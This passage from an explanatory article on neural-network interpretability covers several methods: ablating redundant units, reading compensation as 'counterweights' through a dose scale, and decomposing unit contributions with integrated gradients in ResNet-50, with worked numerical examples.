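A layer can contain many redundant units. In the fourth hidden layer of the photograph network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 units, starting with the highest-scoring, before the network lost its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

Another approach is to remove the main components first and then test the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this to find backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Its ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with four different replacement values, while a ranking based on removing one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

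### Compensation that was there all along

When researchers ablate one component of a language model, others often seem to make up for the loss. This "self-repair" can make a component look less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this self-repair is not a reaction to the damage.

Suppose a unit adds 10 to the score for the right answer, and a later unit reads the first unit's activation and subtracts 4. If an analyst sets the first unit to zero, the later unit has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The later unit is following the same rule as before, even though it seems to have compensated for 4 points of damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a later unit a *counterweight*.

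In one test of whether the network uses a unit, four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The test targeted one or two core units in each model that strongly influenced the verdict. Giving these units the activations from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

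They then varied the core activation in steps, using a scale they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the inserted value, m is the midpoint between the core unit's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original activation. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

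The scale also shows how zero ablation can go wrong. Suppose a core unit's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the unit to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. This replaces the signal for "true" with an unusually strong signal for "false" instead of just removing it. On the false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the correct verdict. Averaging the two results would badly understate the unit's importance. Mean ablation would give a dose of 0 here if the unit's average activation were 4, but the average is rarely the exact midpoint for every pair.

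A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat until the core signal has fallen to some level and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose throughout. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the contributions of later units and other directions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and these lines predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the core signal.

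This is strong evidence for standing opposition in this task, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. The team chose directions whose outgoing weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and read the verdict from a single token. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, where the model had to work out which person a sentence refers to, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven acted as counterweights. The other three may work differently.

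Whether compensation matters depends on the question. In the example with 10 and 4, removing the first unit lowers the score by 6. This figure is right for predicting the effect of removing the unit, but it doesn't measure how strongly the unit itself pushes the answer.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

An analyst can also include a unit's effect on the output in the score from the start. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that estimates how much every unit contributes to the output for each input, then looks for patterns in these contributions instead of in the activations.

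In the simple network with units J and K, a unit's contribution is its weight times its activation. J's contribution equals the whole output, while K's is always 0, whatever its correlation with J, so the analysis excludes K.

For deeper layers, multiplying a unit's activation by the gradient (the change in output per small change in activation) gives a quick estimate of the unit's contribution. This fails for the two redundant cat units. Their sum on a cat image is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change in either has no effect and both contributions are 0. Melander and colleagues mainly use *integrated gradients*, which raise the activations gradually from a baseline and average the gradient along the way. Starting from zero, each cat unit affects the output only in the first half of the path, so its contribution is 0.5. The two contributions add up to the output of 1, although ablating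 either unit alone would have no effect.

The team applied this to ResNet-50 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, computing each channel's contribution to the score of the top class. A sparse autoencoder then grouped channels that tend to contribute together. The groups correlated more strongly with the image classes than single channels did, and more strongly than groups based on activations, especially in the middle layers.

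They checked the groups by intervention. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two most relevant groups, greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but hardly affected other classes. When only the chosen channels were kept, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across the 1,000 classes, the method needed fewer channels to disable a class than the same procedure based on activations. That comparison is the best evidence for the method, because it applies the same causal test to both versions.

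The method also beat activations in a vision transformer, but its ablations were less effective there than in ResNet-50. Contributions still depend on the output the analyst chooses and on the baseline, just as ablation depends on the replacement value. A confidence unit could contribute to the top class's score by scaling every score. The method can instead use the output's entropy as its target, which would suit such a unit better.
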